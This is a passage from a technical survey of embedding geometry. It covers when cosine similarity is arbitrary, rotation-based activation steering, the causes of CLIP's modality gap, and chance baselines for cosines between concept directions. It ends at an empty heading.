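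In models that score by dot product, vector length directly affects the predictions. A recommender system, for example, may represent each user and item as a vector and use their dot product to predict how much the user will like the item. Steck and colleagues note that practitioners have found cosine similarity sometimes better and sometimes worse than the plain dot product.

### When are cosines arbitrary?

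Steck and colleagues attribute some of this inconsistency to how such recommenders are trained. One common training method penalizes only the product of the two learned matrices that produce the user and item vectors. Multiplying a coordinate by a factor in every item vector and dividing it by the same factor in every user vector leaves that product unchanged.

Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has (2, 1). The user's scores for the items are 3 and 1, and the items' cosine is 0. If we triple the items' first coordinate and divide the user's by 3, the items become (3, 1) and (3, −1) and the user becomes (2/3, 1). The scores are still 3 and 1, but the items' cosine is now 0.8. Steck and colleagues show that when there are as many dimensions as items, one choice of factors makes the cosine between any two different items exactly 0.

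A second training method penalizes the user and item matrices separately, which gives the cosines unique values. Steck and colleagues leave open whether those cosines are the best measure of similarity. They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters. The grids of item cosines looked very different under three reasonable rescalings, but they compared the grids only by eye and did not score how well each recovered the clusters.

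Steck and colleagues' argument that cosines are arbitrary mostly fails for models trained on cosines. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* offers a proof that no coordinate rescaling can keep every item at unit length, but some sets of embeddings are exceptions. For example, the unit vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) keep length 1 if we multiply their first coordinates by √1.5 and their second by √0.5, yet their cosine rises from 0 to 0.5. Their lengths stay the same only because the two vectors have the same squared coordinates, which isn't true of a large, varied set of embeddings. In CLIP's 512-dimensional space, about 131,000 embeddings in general position are enough to ensure that any linear map keeping them all at unit length is a rotation or reflection, which leaves cosines unchanged, and CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs. Its cosines are therefore not arbitrary in Steck and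 colleagues' sense, though they are still affected by the embeddings' mean offset and unequal variance.

Normalizing after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary factors have already changed the directions. Steck and colleagues suggest that layer normalization may make it easier to train on cosines, but its learned gains reintroduce arbitrary scaling. Doubling one gain and halving the matching coordinate of every unembedding vector leaves a language model's predictions unchanged, which is a special case of the freedom that Park and colleagues described. In a model with separate input and output tables, the cosines between unembedding vectors therefore depend on how training happened to divide the scale between the gains and those vectors.

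### Steering by rotation

Adding a steering vector changes an activation's length as well as its direction. Some researchers rotate the activation instead. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates it within a fixed plane and treats vector addition and the removal of a direction as special cases. You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, rotate it directly toward a unit concept direction μ. If θ is the angle between μ and the activation's direction ĥ, moving a fraction t of the way gives

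ĥ′ = [sin((1 − t)θ) ĥ + sin(tθ) μ] / sin θ

The method then restores the activation's original length. If the activation starts at a right angle to the desired direction, each third of the path turns it by 30°, whereas adding the same vector three times in the earlier example turned it by 45°, then 18°, then 8°. A gate ensures that the method rotates an activation only if it points far enough away from the desired direction.

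You et al. tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They used the mean difference between true and false answers as the concept direction. Each multiple-choice figure below is the average of three scores, and each open-ended figure is the rate of truthful answers multiplied by the rate of informative answers.

| Model and test | No steering | Adding the mean difference | Gated rotation |
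|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 38.2 | 40.5 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, open-ended | 48.2 | 49.7 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 39.2 | 43.2 | 51.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, open-ended | 74.4 | 68.0 | 77.8 |

Only the rotation had a gate, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of rotating. In a separate comparison without the gate, rotation scored 8 to 10 points higher on multiple choice when both methods reduced the effective rank of the activations by a similar amount. But preserving length didn't prevent damage from strong steering. On the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest setting raised truthful answers from 38% to 97% but cut informative ones from 96% to 12%.

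Gates also make it harder to compare steering methods at equal side effects. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) matched rotation and addition by how much each changed predictions on neutral text. For some directions, the gate was two to ten times as open on the test questions as on the neutral text, so the two methods could have equal side effects but steer with different strength.

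Comparisons of rotation and addition with matched gates give mixed results. *GGSS* (2026) used steering to reduce bias in models that answer questions about images. Rotation and addition were statistically indistinguishable in the 4- and 7-billion-parameter models. Rotation was clearly better in Pixtral-12B, where addition also lowered the score on a general test of visual ability by 6.3 points. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) found rotation more effective than a matched addition on harmful prompts.

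Aparin and Gaintseva separated the effects of angle and length most directly. For each token, they added just enough of the concept direction to bring the activation to the same angle as rotation did, so the two results differed only in length. An activation that starts perpendicular to the concept becomes 40% longer when addition brings it to a cosine of 0.7. At such strong settings, rotation often damaged the model's predictions of ordinary text and its general knowledge much more than addition did. Lengthening the rotated activations by 20% reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the concept scores by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

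That result weakens a main reason for rotating. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026), for example, restores the original length on the grounds that activation lengths vary little within a layer. Aparin and Gaintseva found that the standard deviation of lengths at the last prompt token was 6% to 9% of the mean in Llama and Qwen, but 53% in Gemma-2-9B.

The extra length may limit how far later layers can turn the activation in response to an unusual input. This is more likely than the suggestion that a longer activation has more room for information besides the concept. The concept's share of the activation depends only on the angle between the activation and the concept direction, and in Llama and Qwen the next layer normalizes its input, so the extra length doesn't change what that layer receives. Measuring how much each later layer turns the activation,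 with and without the extra length, would test the first explanation.

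## Why do image and text embeddings form separate groups?

CLIP's image and text embeddings stay apart even though training pulls matched pairs together. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) named this separation the modality gap and also found it in similar models trained on videos, medical images and amino-acid sequences.

### Measuring the gap

The gap is the difference between the mean image embedding and the mean text embedding, after scaling to unit length:

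Δ = (1/N) Σᵢ xᵢ − (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢ

Here xᵢ is the embedding of image i and yᵢ is the embedding of its caption. For CLIP, the length of Δ is 0.82, out of a possible 2, on 5,000 pairs from MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with written captions. Some papers instead use the same phrase for the difference between a model's performance on a task with images and with text.

The length of Δ depends on how tightly each modality clusters as well as on where the clusters lie, because the mean of unit vectors gets shorter as they spread out. If the two means are perpendicular, Δ has a length of 0.99 when both means have length 0.7, but only 0.42 when both have length 0.3. The choice of data therefore affects the length of Δ. Restrepo, Martins and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision–Language Embeddings*, found that CLIP's mean image embedding has a length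 of 0.65 for a set of social media posts and 0.97 for a set of chest X-rays. Yi, Douady and Chen (2025), in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, avoid this dependence by measuring the angle between the means, which is 71° to 75° for CLIP on three image-classification datasets.

Two clouds can also have the same mean but different shapes. Suppose the image embeddings are (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and the text embeddings are (0, 1) and (0, −1). Both means lie at the origin, so the gap is 0, yet every image is at right angles to every text. Researchers often test how accurately a linear classifier can tell images from text, but no straight line separates these points. The covariance matrices do differ, because the images vary only in the first coordinate and the texts only in the second.

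Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, also note that Δ does not depend on which image belongs with which caption. They propose dividing the average distance between matched images and captions by the sum of that distance and a typical distance within one modality. This ratio is 0 only if every matched pair coincides, so it would be above 0 for the separated groups in the four-point example.

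In CLIP, a few coordinates account for most of the gap. Schrodi and colleagues found that most coordinates have similar means for images and text, but two are enough to separate the modalities perfectly. Levi and Gilboa found a similar pattern in another version of CLIP, where they counted nine coordinates that indicate modality. Like the dominant dimensions of language models, these coordinates can strongly affect cosine similarity while carrying little information about the content of a picture or sentence.

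### Separation before training

Image and text embeddings are already separate before training begins. Liang and colleagues measured the average cosine between random pairs of embeddings and found that it was between 0.47 and 0.56 in three trained encoders, two for images and one for text, and 0.99 in an untrained image network. Embeddings also formed a narrow cone when the inputs were random noise, so a mean offset can arise without any imbalance in word frequency.

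The cause is the nonlinear functions between a network's layers. ReLU, a common one, replaces every negative coordinate with 0, so no two outputs can point in opposite directions. In a wide layer with random weights and no added constants, two perpendicular inputs of any length produce outputs with a cosine of about 0.32 (1/π). A second such layer raises it to 0.49. Liang and colleagues proved that a random ReLU layer very probably increases the cosine between two vectors of similar length that aren't already nearly parallel. Networks without nonlinear functions showed little of this effect.

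A network's initial random weights determine where its cone of embeddings points. When Liang and colleagues initialized the same network 25 times and gave each version the same data, each version's embeddings formed a separate cluster. CLIP's image and text encoders start with different random weights, so their embeddings would begin apart even if both encoders processed images. With ordinary random weights, the initial gap on MS COCO was 1.19.

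### Training can open a gap by itself

An initial gap doesn't explain why a gap remains after training, since the contrastive loss is lowest when matched image and text embeddings coincide and the pairs are spread evenly over the sphere. Liang and colleagues trained two CLIP models from scratch on MS COCO with the temperature fixed at 0.01. One started from ordinary random weights, and its gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. For the other, they first applied a rotation or reflection that brought the text embeddings close to the image embeddings, and its gap grew from 0.04 to 0.75. Training opened a gap even when the embeddings started close together, but the starting point still affected the gap's final size.

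Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, removed more of the suspected causes at once. They replaced CLIP's text encoder with a second image encoder, paired each image with an identical copy, and shifted one encoder's embeddings so that the two sets initially overlapped. They then trained on 2,048 images until the loss reached zero. Afterwards, a linear classifier could identify which encoder had produced an embedding with 100% accuracy. But the means of the two sets were only 0.06 apart, so this experiment doesn't account for the size of CLIP's gap.

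Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, trained two image encoders with identical starting weights on pairs of randomly distorted copies of each handwritten digit. At a temperature of 0.01, the gap between the two encoders' embeddings reached 0.75, and a linear classifier separated the two sets perfectly. At 0.09, the gap was 0.07 and the classifier did little better than guessing.

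### Temperature and mismatched pairs

Liang and colleagues had also found that temperature affects the gap. They shifted CLIP's image and text embeddings toward each other along Δ, rescaled them to unit length and recalculated the loss. At a temperature of 0.01, the loss was lowest at the original gap of 0.82 and rose as the gap closed. At higher temperatures, closing the gap lowered the loss. CLIP had already been trained to have a low loss at 0.01, which weakens this test. Their fine-tuning experiment is stronger evidence. They trained CLIP further at six temperatures and found that higher temperatures led to smaller final gaps.

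*Towards understanding the modality gap in CLIP* (Shi, Welle and colleagues, 2023) attributes the gap to local minima, which are arrangements that any small change makes worse. When Fahim and colleagues trained a three-dimensional version of CLIP on 1,000 image–text pairs, the gap closed, so these minima aren't inevitable. After fine-tuning with the usual loss, the gap was wider in larger spaces, at 0.10 in 32 dimensions, 0.31 in 64 and 0.66 in 128.

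Yaras, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning*, offer a simple model of the effect of temperature. Suppose every image has the same coordinate γ along the gap and every text has −γ. Let hᵢ and kⱼ be unit vectors for the rest of image i and text j. The cosine between the full embeddings is then

xᵢ·yⱼ = (1 − γ²) hᵢ·kⱼ − γ²

The subtracted γ² is the same for every pairing, so it cancels in the softmax. The factor 1 − γ² shrinks all the differences between cosines, just as a higher temperature would. If the means differ only along this coordinate, a gap of 0.82 corresponds to γ = 0.41 and a factor of 0.83. Closing the gap would then have the same effect on the loss as lowering the temperature by 17%.

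CLIP learns its temperature during training, and lowering it sharpens the scores much faster than closing the gap does. Once the scores are sharp and the pairs correctly matched, the remaining loss is small and does little to close the gap. Yaras and colleagues proved that the gap then shrinks no faster than in proportion to 1/(log t)², where t is training time. Going from a thousand steps to a million reduces this bound only by a factor of four. The proof assumes that every matched pair scores higher than every mismatched one by a fixed margin throughout training. In a test on MS COCO, the gap followed the predicted curve even though many pairs were still mismatched. The final gap was 0.29 with a learned temperature, and 0.12, 0.03 and 0.02 with the temperature fixed at 0.04, 0.07 and 0.1, respectively.

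The gap's slow closing is probably only part of the explanation. CLIP's training code keeps the temperature from falling below 0.01, and CLIP reached that limit. After that, only narrowing the gap could have sharpened the scores across all pairs, but a large gap remained.

Mismatched pairs help explain why. A pair is mismatched in this sense when an image lies closer to some other caption than to its own. Suppose that, without a gap, the closer caption's cosine exceeds the correct one's by 0.1. At a temperature of 0.01, the loss for that image is about 10. A gap of 0.82 shrinks the difference to 0.083 and the loss to about 8.3. The same gap slightly raises the loss for an image whose correct caption is ahead by 0.1. With only one competing caption, the two effects compare as follows:

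| Temperature | Loss saved on a mismatched pair | Loss added on a matched pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.7 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.008 |

At a temperature of 0.01, one mismatched pair affects the loss more than thousands of matched ones, so a gap between image and text embeddings can lower the total loss even if mismatches are rare. At a temperature of 1, a mismatched pair and a matched pair have nearly equal effects, so closing the gap lowers the total loss when most pairs are matched.

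Two small experiments fit this account. Liang and colleagues simulated six image–text pairs on a sphere, two of them mismatched, and found that closing the gap raised the loss at low temperatures. Closing the gap no longer raised the loss when they removed the mismatches. At the start of training, almost every pair is mismatched because the embeddings are random. Yaras and colleagues initialized CLIP 100 times, and the gap widened during the first ten training steps every time.

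### Captions that say less than images

A photograph of a dog on a beach might be captioned "my dog", "a sunny day" or "Brighton, 2014", and the photograph doesn't determine which. Schrodi and colleagues call this an information imbalance and consider it the main cause of the gap between image and text embeddings. Because the encoders can't align every image with its caption perfectly, training lowers the loss further by moving images away from the wrong captions, which separates the two groups.

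To test this, they made images of digits that varied in color, size, thickness and other attributes. Each caption named the digit and some number of its attributes. With the same images, the gap was smaller when the captions included more attributes. With complete captions, training closed even a large initial gap. They also trained CLIP models on CC12M, a collection of about 12 million images with text from the web, and found larger gaps after deleting half or three quarters of each caption.

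In another experiment, they trained a model on full captions and then fine-tuned it on captions cut to a quarter of their length, which made correct predictions less certain. They fine-tuned one version with an adjustable temperature and another with a frozen one. Both ended with similarly uncertain predictions, but the gap widened much more in the version with the frozen temperature. The model of Yaras and colleagues would predict this, since a wider gap and a higher temperature soften the scores in the same way.

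Information imbalance may be too narrow an explanation for the gap. In Mager and colleagues' digit experiment, a large gap formed even though neither distorted copy contained systematically more information than the other. Each copy had random distortions that couldn't be inferred from the other. Shortening captions makes them less informative than the images but also makes the pairs harder to match, so Schrodi and colleagues' experiments don't show which change widens the gap.

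### Two off-center ellipsoids

Levi and Gilboa looked at CLIP's embeddings before they are scaled to unit length. The image embeddings form a thin shell around their mean. Their distances from it average 7.6, with a standard deviation of 0.4, so almost no image lies close to the mean. The captions form another shell. Both shells are ellipsoids because some coordinates vary much more than others, and both are tilted because the coordinates are correlated. Their centers lie well away from the origin and from each other, so the images and captions form separate cones when seen from the origin, with a gap between them.

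Levi and Gilboa argue that embeddings of frequent concepts form a smaller angle, measured from the origin, with the mean of their modality, although all embeddings are about equally far from that mean. An image embedding that points in almost the same direction as the mean has fairly similar cosines with the other image embeddings. This placement would reduce the penalty for false negatives and let CLIP represent uncertainty about individual concepts, whereas temperature affects all concepts equally.

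Conformity is an image's average cosine with all the other images, and is meant to measure how common the image's content is. Its correlation of 0.9998 with the image's cosine to the mean follows almost entirely from the definition. For a unit vector u, the average of u·uⱼ over all images j equals u·ū, where ū is the average of the unit vectors uⱼ. This is the cosine between u and ū multiplied by a constant. Counting how often each concept occurs in the training captions would test the claim about frequency more directly.

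One suggested reason for the gap is that images and captions have different distributions of conformity, which match best when the ellipsoids are in their actual positions. This is a possible benefit of the gap, but it doesn't explain how training produces the gap.

### Does dimension collapse cause the gap?

Yi and colleagues attribute the gap between image and text embeddings to dimension collapse, in which embeddings occupy fewer dimensions than the space provides. They analyze the lowest possible loss as the number of pairs in a batch grows without limit, assuming that each modality follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a symmetrical cluster on the sphere that resembles a bell curve. With no further constraint, the gap disappears at that minimum. If the clusters must keep a fixed concentration, their centers still converge. But if images lie in one hyperplane (a flat subspace with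 one dimension fewer than the whole space) and texts in another, with an angle of at least φ_min between them, the angle between the two centers converges to φ_min.

CLIP's embeddings show signs of collapse. On MS COCO, they don't vary along some directions, and the image and text subspaces overlap only partly. But the proof assumes the minimum angle φ_min without explaining why training can't bring the hyperplanes closer together. The ideal minimum it describes also doesn't depend on temperature or starting weights, though both had large effects in Liang and colleagues' experiments.

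Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, give a counterexample to the claim that the gap between image and text embeddings requires collapse. They started with two separate clusters that varied equally in every direction and moved the points by gradient descent on the contrastive loss. The loss fell almost to zero, but the gap remained.

They explain this in two stages. When the clusters are tight and far apart, the texts closest to the images receive the most softmax weight from images they don't match. Those texts move away while the texts farthest from the images move closer, which removes the variance along the gap. Later, when nearly every point matches its partner, the total softmax weight on each text is about 1. The attraction and repulsion along the gap then cancel, and training aligns the pairs only in the other directions. This leaves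 a constant gap perpendicular to the variation within each modality, as Yaras and colleagues assume. In this explanation, training produces the collapse along the gap, so it doesn't have to exist beforehand. However, the simulations moved each point independently, whereas a real encoder can't adjust one embedding without affecting others.

### Which explanations fit together?

Most of these accounts are compatible. Random weights can separate the modalities at the start, a fast-falling temperature can leave little pressure to bring them together, and ambiguous captions can make some separation useful. The accounts conflict when one of these is said to be the fundamental cause. Mager and colleagues showed with digits that a large gap can form without separate starting points or two modalities, but Liang and colleagues' two training runs show that the starting point still matters.

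All of the mechanisms depend on CLIP's loss comparing images only with texts. Mager and colleagues tested how much this matters by swapping the image and text embeddings of some pairs in each batch, so that training also compared images with images and texts with texts. In the simple model above, an incorrect match from the same modality has γ² added to its cosine, while the correct match still has γ² subtracted. For a gap of 0.82, this gives the incorrect match an advantage of 0.34. At a temperature of 0.01, that advantage multiplies its softmax weight by more than a hundred trillion, so the gap greatly increases the loss.

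Fine-tuning CLIP on MS COCO with the usual loss left a gap of 0.88. Swapping 1% of the pairs reduced it to 0.12, although a linear classifier could still identify the modality 74% of the time. Swapping half reduced it to 0.05. Retrieval accuracy barely changed in either case. The captions were as incomplete as before and the temperature was still low, although it started at 0.02 instead of 0.01. Incomplete captions and a low temperature evidently sustain a large gap only when the loss never compares embeddings within a modality.

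## Which concept measurements does uneven geometry distort?

A mean offset distorts cosines between embeddings, but it cancels in any difference between them, including a difference of means. Unequal variance remains after subtraction, and it affects cosines between concept directions, the weights of a regularized probe, and the similarity that unrelated directions have by chance.

### What an offset does to cosines

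Write each embedding as m + r, where m is the mean embedding and r is the residual, the part that varies from one embedding to another. If the residuals are perpendicular to m, the cosine between two embeddings is

cos(m + r₁, m + r₂) = (‖m‖² + r₁·r₂) / √[(‖m‖² + ‖r₁‖²)(‖m‖² + ‖r₂‖²)]

With an offset of length 3 and residuals of length 1, this simplifies to 0.9 + 0.1 cos(r₁, r₂). Unrelated items, whose residuals are perpendicular, have a cosine of 0.9, and opposites have 0.8. The offset compresses all cosines into the interval from 0.8 to 1, so a fixed cutoff for "similar" is no longer meaningful. The ranking stays the same, so a search for an item's nearest neighbors returns the same list as it would without the offset.

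The ranking can change when the residuals differ in length. Suppose the offset is still 3 and a query has a residual of length 1:

| Candidate | Residual length | Cosine of its residual with the query's | Cosine of its embedding with the query's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related | 3 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| Unrelated | 0.5 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Opposite | 0.5 | −1 | 0.88 |

The related candidate ranks last, below even the opposite candidate. An embedding with a short residual points almost the same way as the mean, which gives it a high cosine with most queries. Scaling the embeddings to unit length does not change these values. Subtracting the mean restores the order in the third column.

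When the offset is much longer than the residuals, the cosine is close to 1 − ‖r₁ − r₂‖² / (2‖m‖²), so ranking by cosine is nearly the same as ranking by the straight-line distance between residuals. That distance can be a sensible measure of similarity, but it depends on the lengths of the residuals, which people who choose cosine usually want to ignore.

*On the distribution of cosine similarity with application to biology* (Smith, Ortmann and colleagues, 2023) gives an approximate formula for the average cosine between random embeddings, ‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + tr Σ), where tr Σ is the average squared length of a residual. For the example above, the formula gives 0.9. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) measured an average of about 0.75 between random activations of the same modality in UniAR, a model that generates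 both text and images. By the formula, the offset is about 1.7 times as long as a typical residual. Zeng and colleagues centered the activations before comparing them, but their steering vectors needed no centering because they were mean differences.

### Which changes leave a measurement the same?

Yao and colleagues sort measurements by which changes of coordinates leave them the same. They consider changes of the form h → Ah + t, which apply an invertible linear map A to every embedding and then shift it by t. If A only rotates or reflects the space, lengths and angles stay the same. If A also scales the space uniformly, it preserves angles but changes lengths. Any other A stretches some directions more than others and changes angles too, although straight lines stay straight and parallel lines stay parallel. The following table applies their analysis to common measurements, where "yes"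 means that the result stays the same under the change.

| Measurement | Shift | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Uneven stretching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether word pairs share a constant offset | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Predictions of an unregularized probe with a constant term | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cosine between raw embeddings | no | yes | yes | no |
| Cosine between centered embeddings | yes | yes | yes | no |
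| Cosine between two mean differences | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Effective dimension | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Predictions of a regularized probe | yes | yes | no | no |
| Length of a mean difference | yes | yes | no | no |

Adding the same vector to every embedding doesn't change the difference between two means. A probe that scores embeddings by w·h + b can compensate for the shift by changing the constant b, which a probe without a constant can't do.

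An analysis with several steps is usually only as robust as its most sensitive step. Yao and colleagues give the example of SVCCA, a method for comparing two networks. Its final step gives the same answer after any invertible linear map, but its first step discards directions with little variance, and stretching the space changes which directions those are.

A similarity measure can be robust to too many changes. Yao and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Kornblith and colleagues about measures that are unaffected by any invertible linear map. Such a measure generally can't distinguish one network from another if the embeddings have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. To be informative, a measure therefore has to depend to some degree on angles or lengths.

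One objection to this kind of audit is that a trained model has one particular set of coordinates, so its angles are facts about that model. Yao and colleagues accept this but reply that anyone who wants to generalize beyond that model should show that the angles recur across training runs.

The objection is weakest in attention layers, where the architecture allows stretching. Multiplying every query by an invertible matrix and every key by the inverse of that matrix's transpose leaves all the query–key dot products the same. The model's outputs don't change, but the cosines between keys can. KeyDiff, a 2025 method for saving memory, deletes stored keys according to their cosine similarity, so it could delete different tokens in two models that compute the same function. Rotary position encoding, a common way to represent word order, restricts the stretching but still allows a separate scale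 for each pair of coordinates, which is enough to change cosines. Yao and colleagues suggest comparing two keys by how much the attention scores would change, on average, if one replaced the other. Stretching queries and keys doesn't affect the residual stream, so this argument doesn't apply to cosines measured there.

### Why a probe is not a steering vector

A steering vector is like a step across a hillside, and a probe is like the slope of the hill. If we measure horizontal distance in meters instead of kilometers, the number for the step becomes a thousand times larger and the number for the slope (height gained per unit of distance) becomes a thousand times smaller, so their product, the height gained, stays the same.

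The product w·v of a probe w and a steering vector v is the amount by which adding v raises the probe's score. A linear map A changes v to Av and w to (Aᵀ)⁻¹w, which leaves w·v unchanged. In the invented film reviews, the mean difference (0, 2) and the probe (−1, 4) have a product of 8, which stayed the same after the rescaling that lowered their cosine from 0.97 to 0.71.

Yao and colleagues proved that in two or more dimensions, no rule for turning probes into steering vectors is consistent under every invertible linear map, except the rule that always returns zero. Choosing an inner product gives a rule, but it is consistent only under rotations and reflections, or also under uniform scaling if only the vector's direction matters. The cosine between a probe and a steering vector therefore depends on which inner product is chosen.

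Adding a probe's weights to activations also requires choosing a scale. Inference-time intervention, a 2023 steering method by Li and colleagues, scales the probe to unit length and multiplies it by the standard deviation of the activations along that direction. This settles the units, but only experiments can show whether a probe that detects a concept well also steers the model well.

Regularization also makes probes depend on scale, because it usually penalizes the squared length of the weight vector. Suppose two coordinates carry a concept equally well, each being 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent. The shortest weight vector that gives scores of 1 and −1 is (0.5, 0.5), which uses both coordinates equally. If we multiply the first coordinate by 3, the shortest weight vector becomes (0.3, 0.1), and the first coordinate now supplies 90% of the score. A regularized probe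 therefore favors directions in which the concept produces large differences, even when a direction with smaller differences carries the same information. The favored directions can be dominant dimensions.

Dropping the penalty often doesn't solve this, because embeddings can have more dimensions than there are labeled examples. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox et al., 2026) trained regularized probes on about 260 to 1,100 examples in spaces of 2,560 to 4,096 dimensions, and every probe separated its training data perfectly. When perfect separation is possible, infinitely many weight vectors achieve it, and the training method determines which one results. Logistic regression without a penalty selects the one with the widest margin. The margin is a distance, so the result still depends on scale.

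### How similar are unrelated directions?

A cosine of 0.3 between two concept directions is hard to interpret without knowing the cosines between unrelated directions. The usual baseline assumes that directions are spread evenly over the whole space. Under that assumption, cosines between random directions in d dimensions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. In 5,000 dimensions the standard deviation is 0.014, so a cosine of 0.3 would be very large.

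Suppose instead that a and b are independent random vectors with mean 0 and covariance matrix S. Their dot product averages 0, and its average square is tr(S²). The squared length of each vector averages tr(S). If the lengths don't vary much, then

standard deviation of cos(a, b) ≈ √tr(S²) / tr(S) = 1/√d_eff

where d_eff is the effective dimension. Smith and colleagues derived this formula for biologists who compare the effects of different drugs on cells. With equal variance in every direction, it reduces to 1/√d. As an example of unequal variance, take 1,000 directions, ten with a variance of 100 and the rest with a variance of 1. The effective dimension is about 39, and the standard deviation is about 0.16 instead of 0.03.

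The same identity can be used in reverse, to estimate how many dimensions a set of directions fills from the spread of their cosines. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) writes the effective dimension as a ratio of dot products. The numerator is the square of the vectors' average dot product with themselves, and the denominator is the average squared dot product between pairs.

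The formula is inaccurate when a single direction dominates, because the vector lengths then vary widely. If one normally distributed coordinate holds half the variance and hundreds of others share the rest evenly, the formula gives 0.5, but the true standard deviation is about 0.34. Scaling the vectors to unit length before computing S removes the error if their mean is still 0.

Any offset also has to be subtracted before computing effective dimension. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) does this and notes that the values are smaller without centering, because the mean direction then dominates. In the example with an offset of 3 and residuals of length 1, leaving the offset in would give an effective dimension of at most 1.23, however many directions the residuals filled.

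More data doesn't lower the chance level of cosine similarity between mean differences. If we divide examples into two groups at random, the covariance of the resulting mean difference is proportional to the covariance of the embeddings. A larger sample makes this difference shorter, but cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, so the differences from two separate samples are just as likely to point the same way as they would be with less data.

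When the two directions come from different distributions, with covariances S₁ and S₂, the standard deviation of their cosine similarity is about √[tr(S₁S₂) / (tr S₁ tr S₂)]. If either covariance is the same in every direction, this equals 1/√d. The usual 1/√d baseline is therefore right for comparing a concept direction with an evenly distributed random one, but generally wrong for comparing two concept directions.

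### Five hundred concept vectors

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) provides a large set of real directions to check this against. The paper studies whether language models can report that a researcher has added a concept's vector to their activations. For each of 500 words, the researchers recorded the activation of Gemma-3 27B at the end of a prompt asking about the word. They subtracted the average activation for 100 unrelated words to get a vector with 5,376 dimensions.

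The cosines between pairs of these vectors have a mean of 0.032 and a standard deviation of 0.281. The low mean shows that subtracting the average removed nearly all of the offset. But an even spread would give a standard deviation of 0.014, about a twentieth of the observed value. By the formula above, a standard deviation of 0.281 implies an effective dimension of about 13. If the cosines followed a bell curve with that standard deviation, roughly 1% of pairs would have a cosine above 0.65. Under an even spread, the cosine exceeded by the same share of pairs would be 0.03.

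Another measurement in the paper supports a low effective dimension. When the 500 vectors are scaled to unit length, their largest principal component holds 18.4% of their variance. That alone limits the effective dimension to about 30, even if the remaining variance is spread evenly.

Some of the spread comes from words that really are related, so 0.281 overstates the chance level for unrelated concepts. Of the 500 words, 450 come from 20 categories, and words in the same category should have similar vectors. But categories alone probably can't explain all of the spread. If all 500 words fell into 20 equal categories, with identical vectors within each category and perpendicular vectors between categories, the standard deviation would be only about 0.21.

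Broader similarities could account for some of the rest. The largest principal component nearly matches the difference between words whose vectors the model often detected and words whose vectors it rarely detected. One end of this difference promotes output tokens such as "facts" and "knowledge", and the other end promotes "confused" and "ambiguous". Two words at the same end are similar, but may not be related in the sense a researcher means. To set a chance level for concept directions, researchers therefore have to decide which shared features count as background.

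### Papers that assume an even spread

The baseline of 1/√d is still common in 2026. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives it for 768-dimensional embeddings and uses three standard deviations, or 0.108, as its significance threshold. Fewer than 0.3% of random pairs fall outside ±0.108 if directions are evenly spread, but about 70% would if their effective dimension were 13.

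Nguyen and colleagues used this baseline to interpret steering vectors. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and built vectors meant to make the models mention the hint in their reasoning. For each of four kinds of hint, the vector was the mean difference between responses that mentioned the hint and responses that didn't. In Gemma-3 12B, three of the four vectors had pairwise cosines of 0.49 to 0.82. They compared these cosines with a chance standard deviation of 0.016 to 0.020 and noted that anything beyond 0.05 exceeds three standard deviations.

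With a standard deviation of 0.28, 0.82 would still be unusual, but 0.49 would be fairly ordinary. The 0.28 comes from a different model and a different kind of vector, so it only illustrates how much the choice of standard deviation matters. The vectors for the different hints also came from the same set of questions, and they could share features of the responses, such as length, that are unrelated to admitting the use of a hint.

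Nguyen and colleagues don't apply their baseline consistently. They describe the fourth vector as unaligned, although its cosines with the other three are −0.13 to −0.20. By their baseline, these values are more than six standard deviations below zero, which would be overwhelming evidence that the vectors point in partly opposite directions. Treating −0.20 as no alignment makes sense only if the chance level is much higher than 0.02.

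Nguyen and colleagues reported a cosine of −0.84 between two of the vectors in the smaller Gemma-3 4B but didn't interpret it. Unequal variance is one possible explanation. If two mean differences both lie mostly along the same dominant dimension, their cosine will be close to 1 or −1, depending only on their signs along that dimension. Recomputing the cosine without the largest coordinates would test this. Their main finding, that a vector built from one kind of hint works about as well on the others, comes from steering experiments and doesn't depend on any of these cosines.

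Zeng and colleagues corrected for the offset when comparing activations, but assumed an even spread when comparing steering vectors. They built a text vector and an image vector for each of several concepts and treated cosines within ±0.03, or two standard deviations, as chance. In two of their three models, 30 of the 42 cosines between matching vectors were above that range. However, chance cosines will be much larger than the 1/√d expected from an even spread if text and images vary along the same few directions, and could be smaller if they vary along mostly different ones.

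Random vectors in high-dimensional spaces are nearly perpendicular, as Lee and colleagues note, so a cosine near 0 between two concept directions may not reveal anything about the concepts.

### Baselines that match how a direction was built

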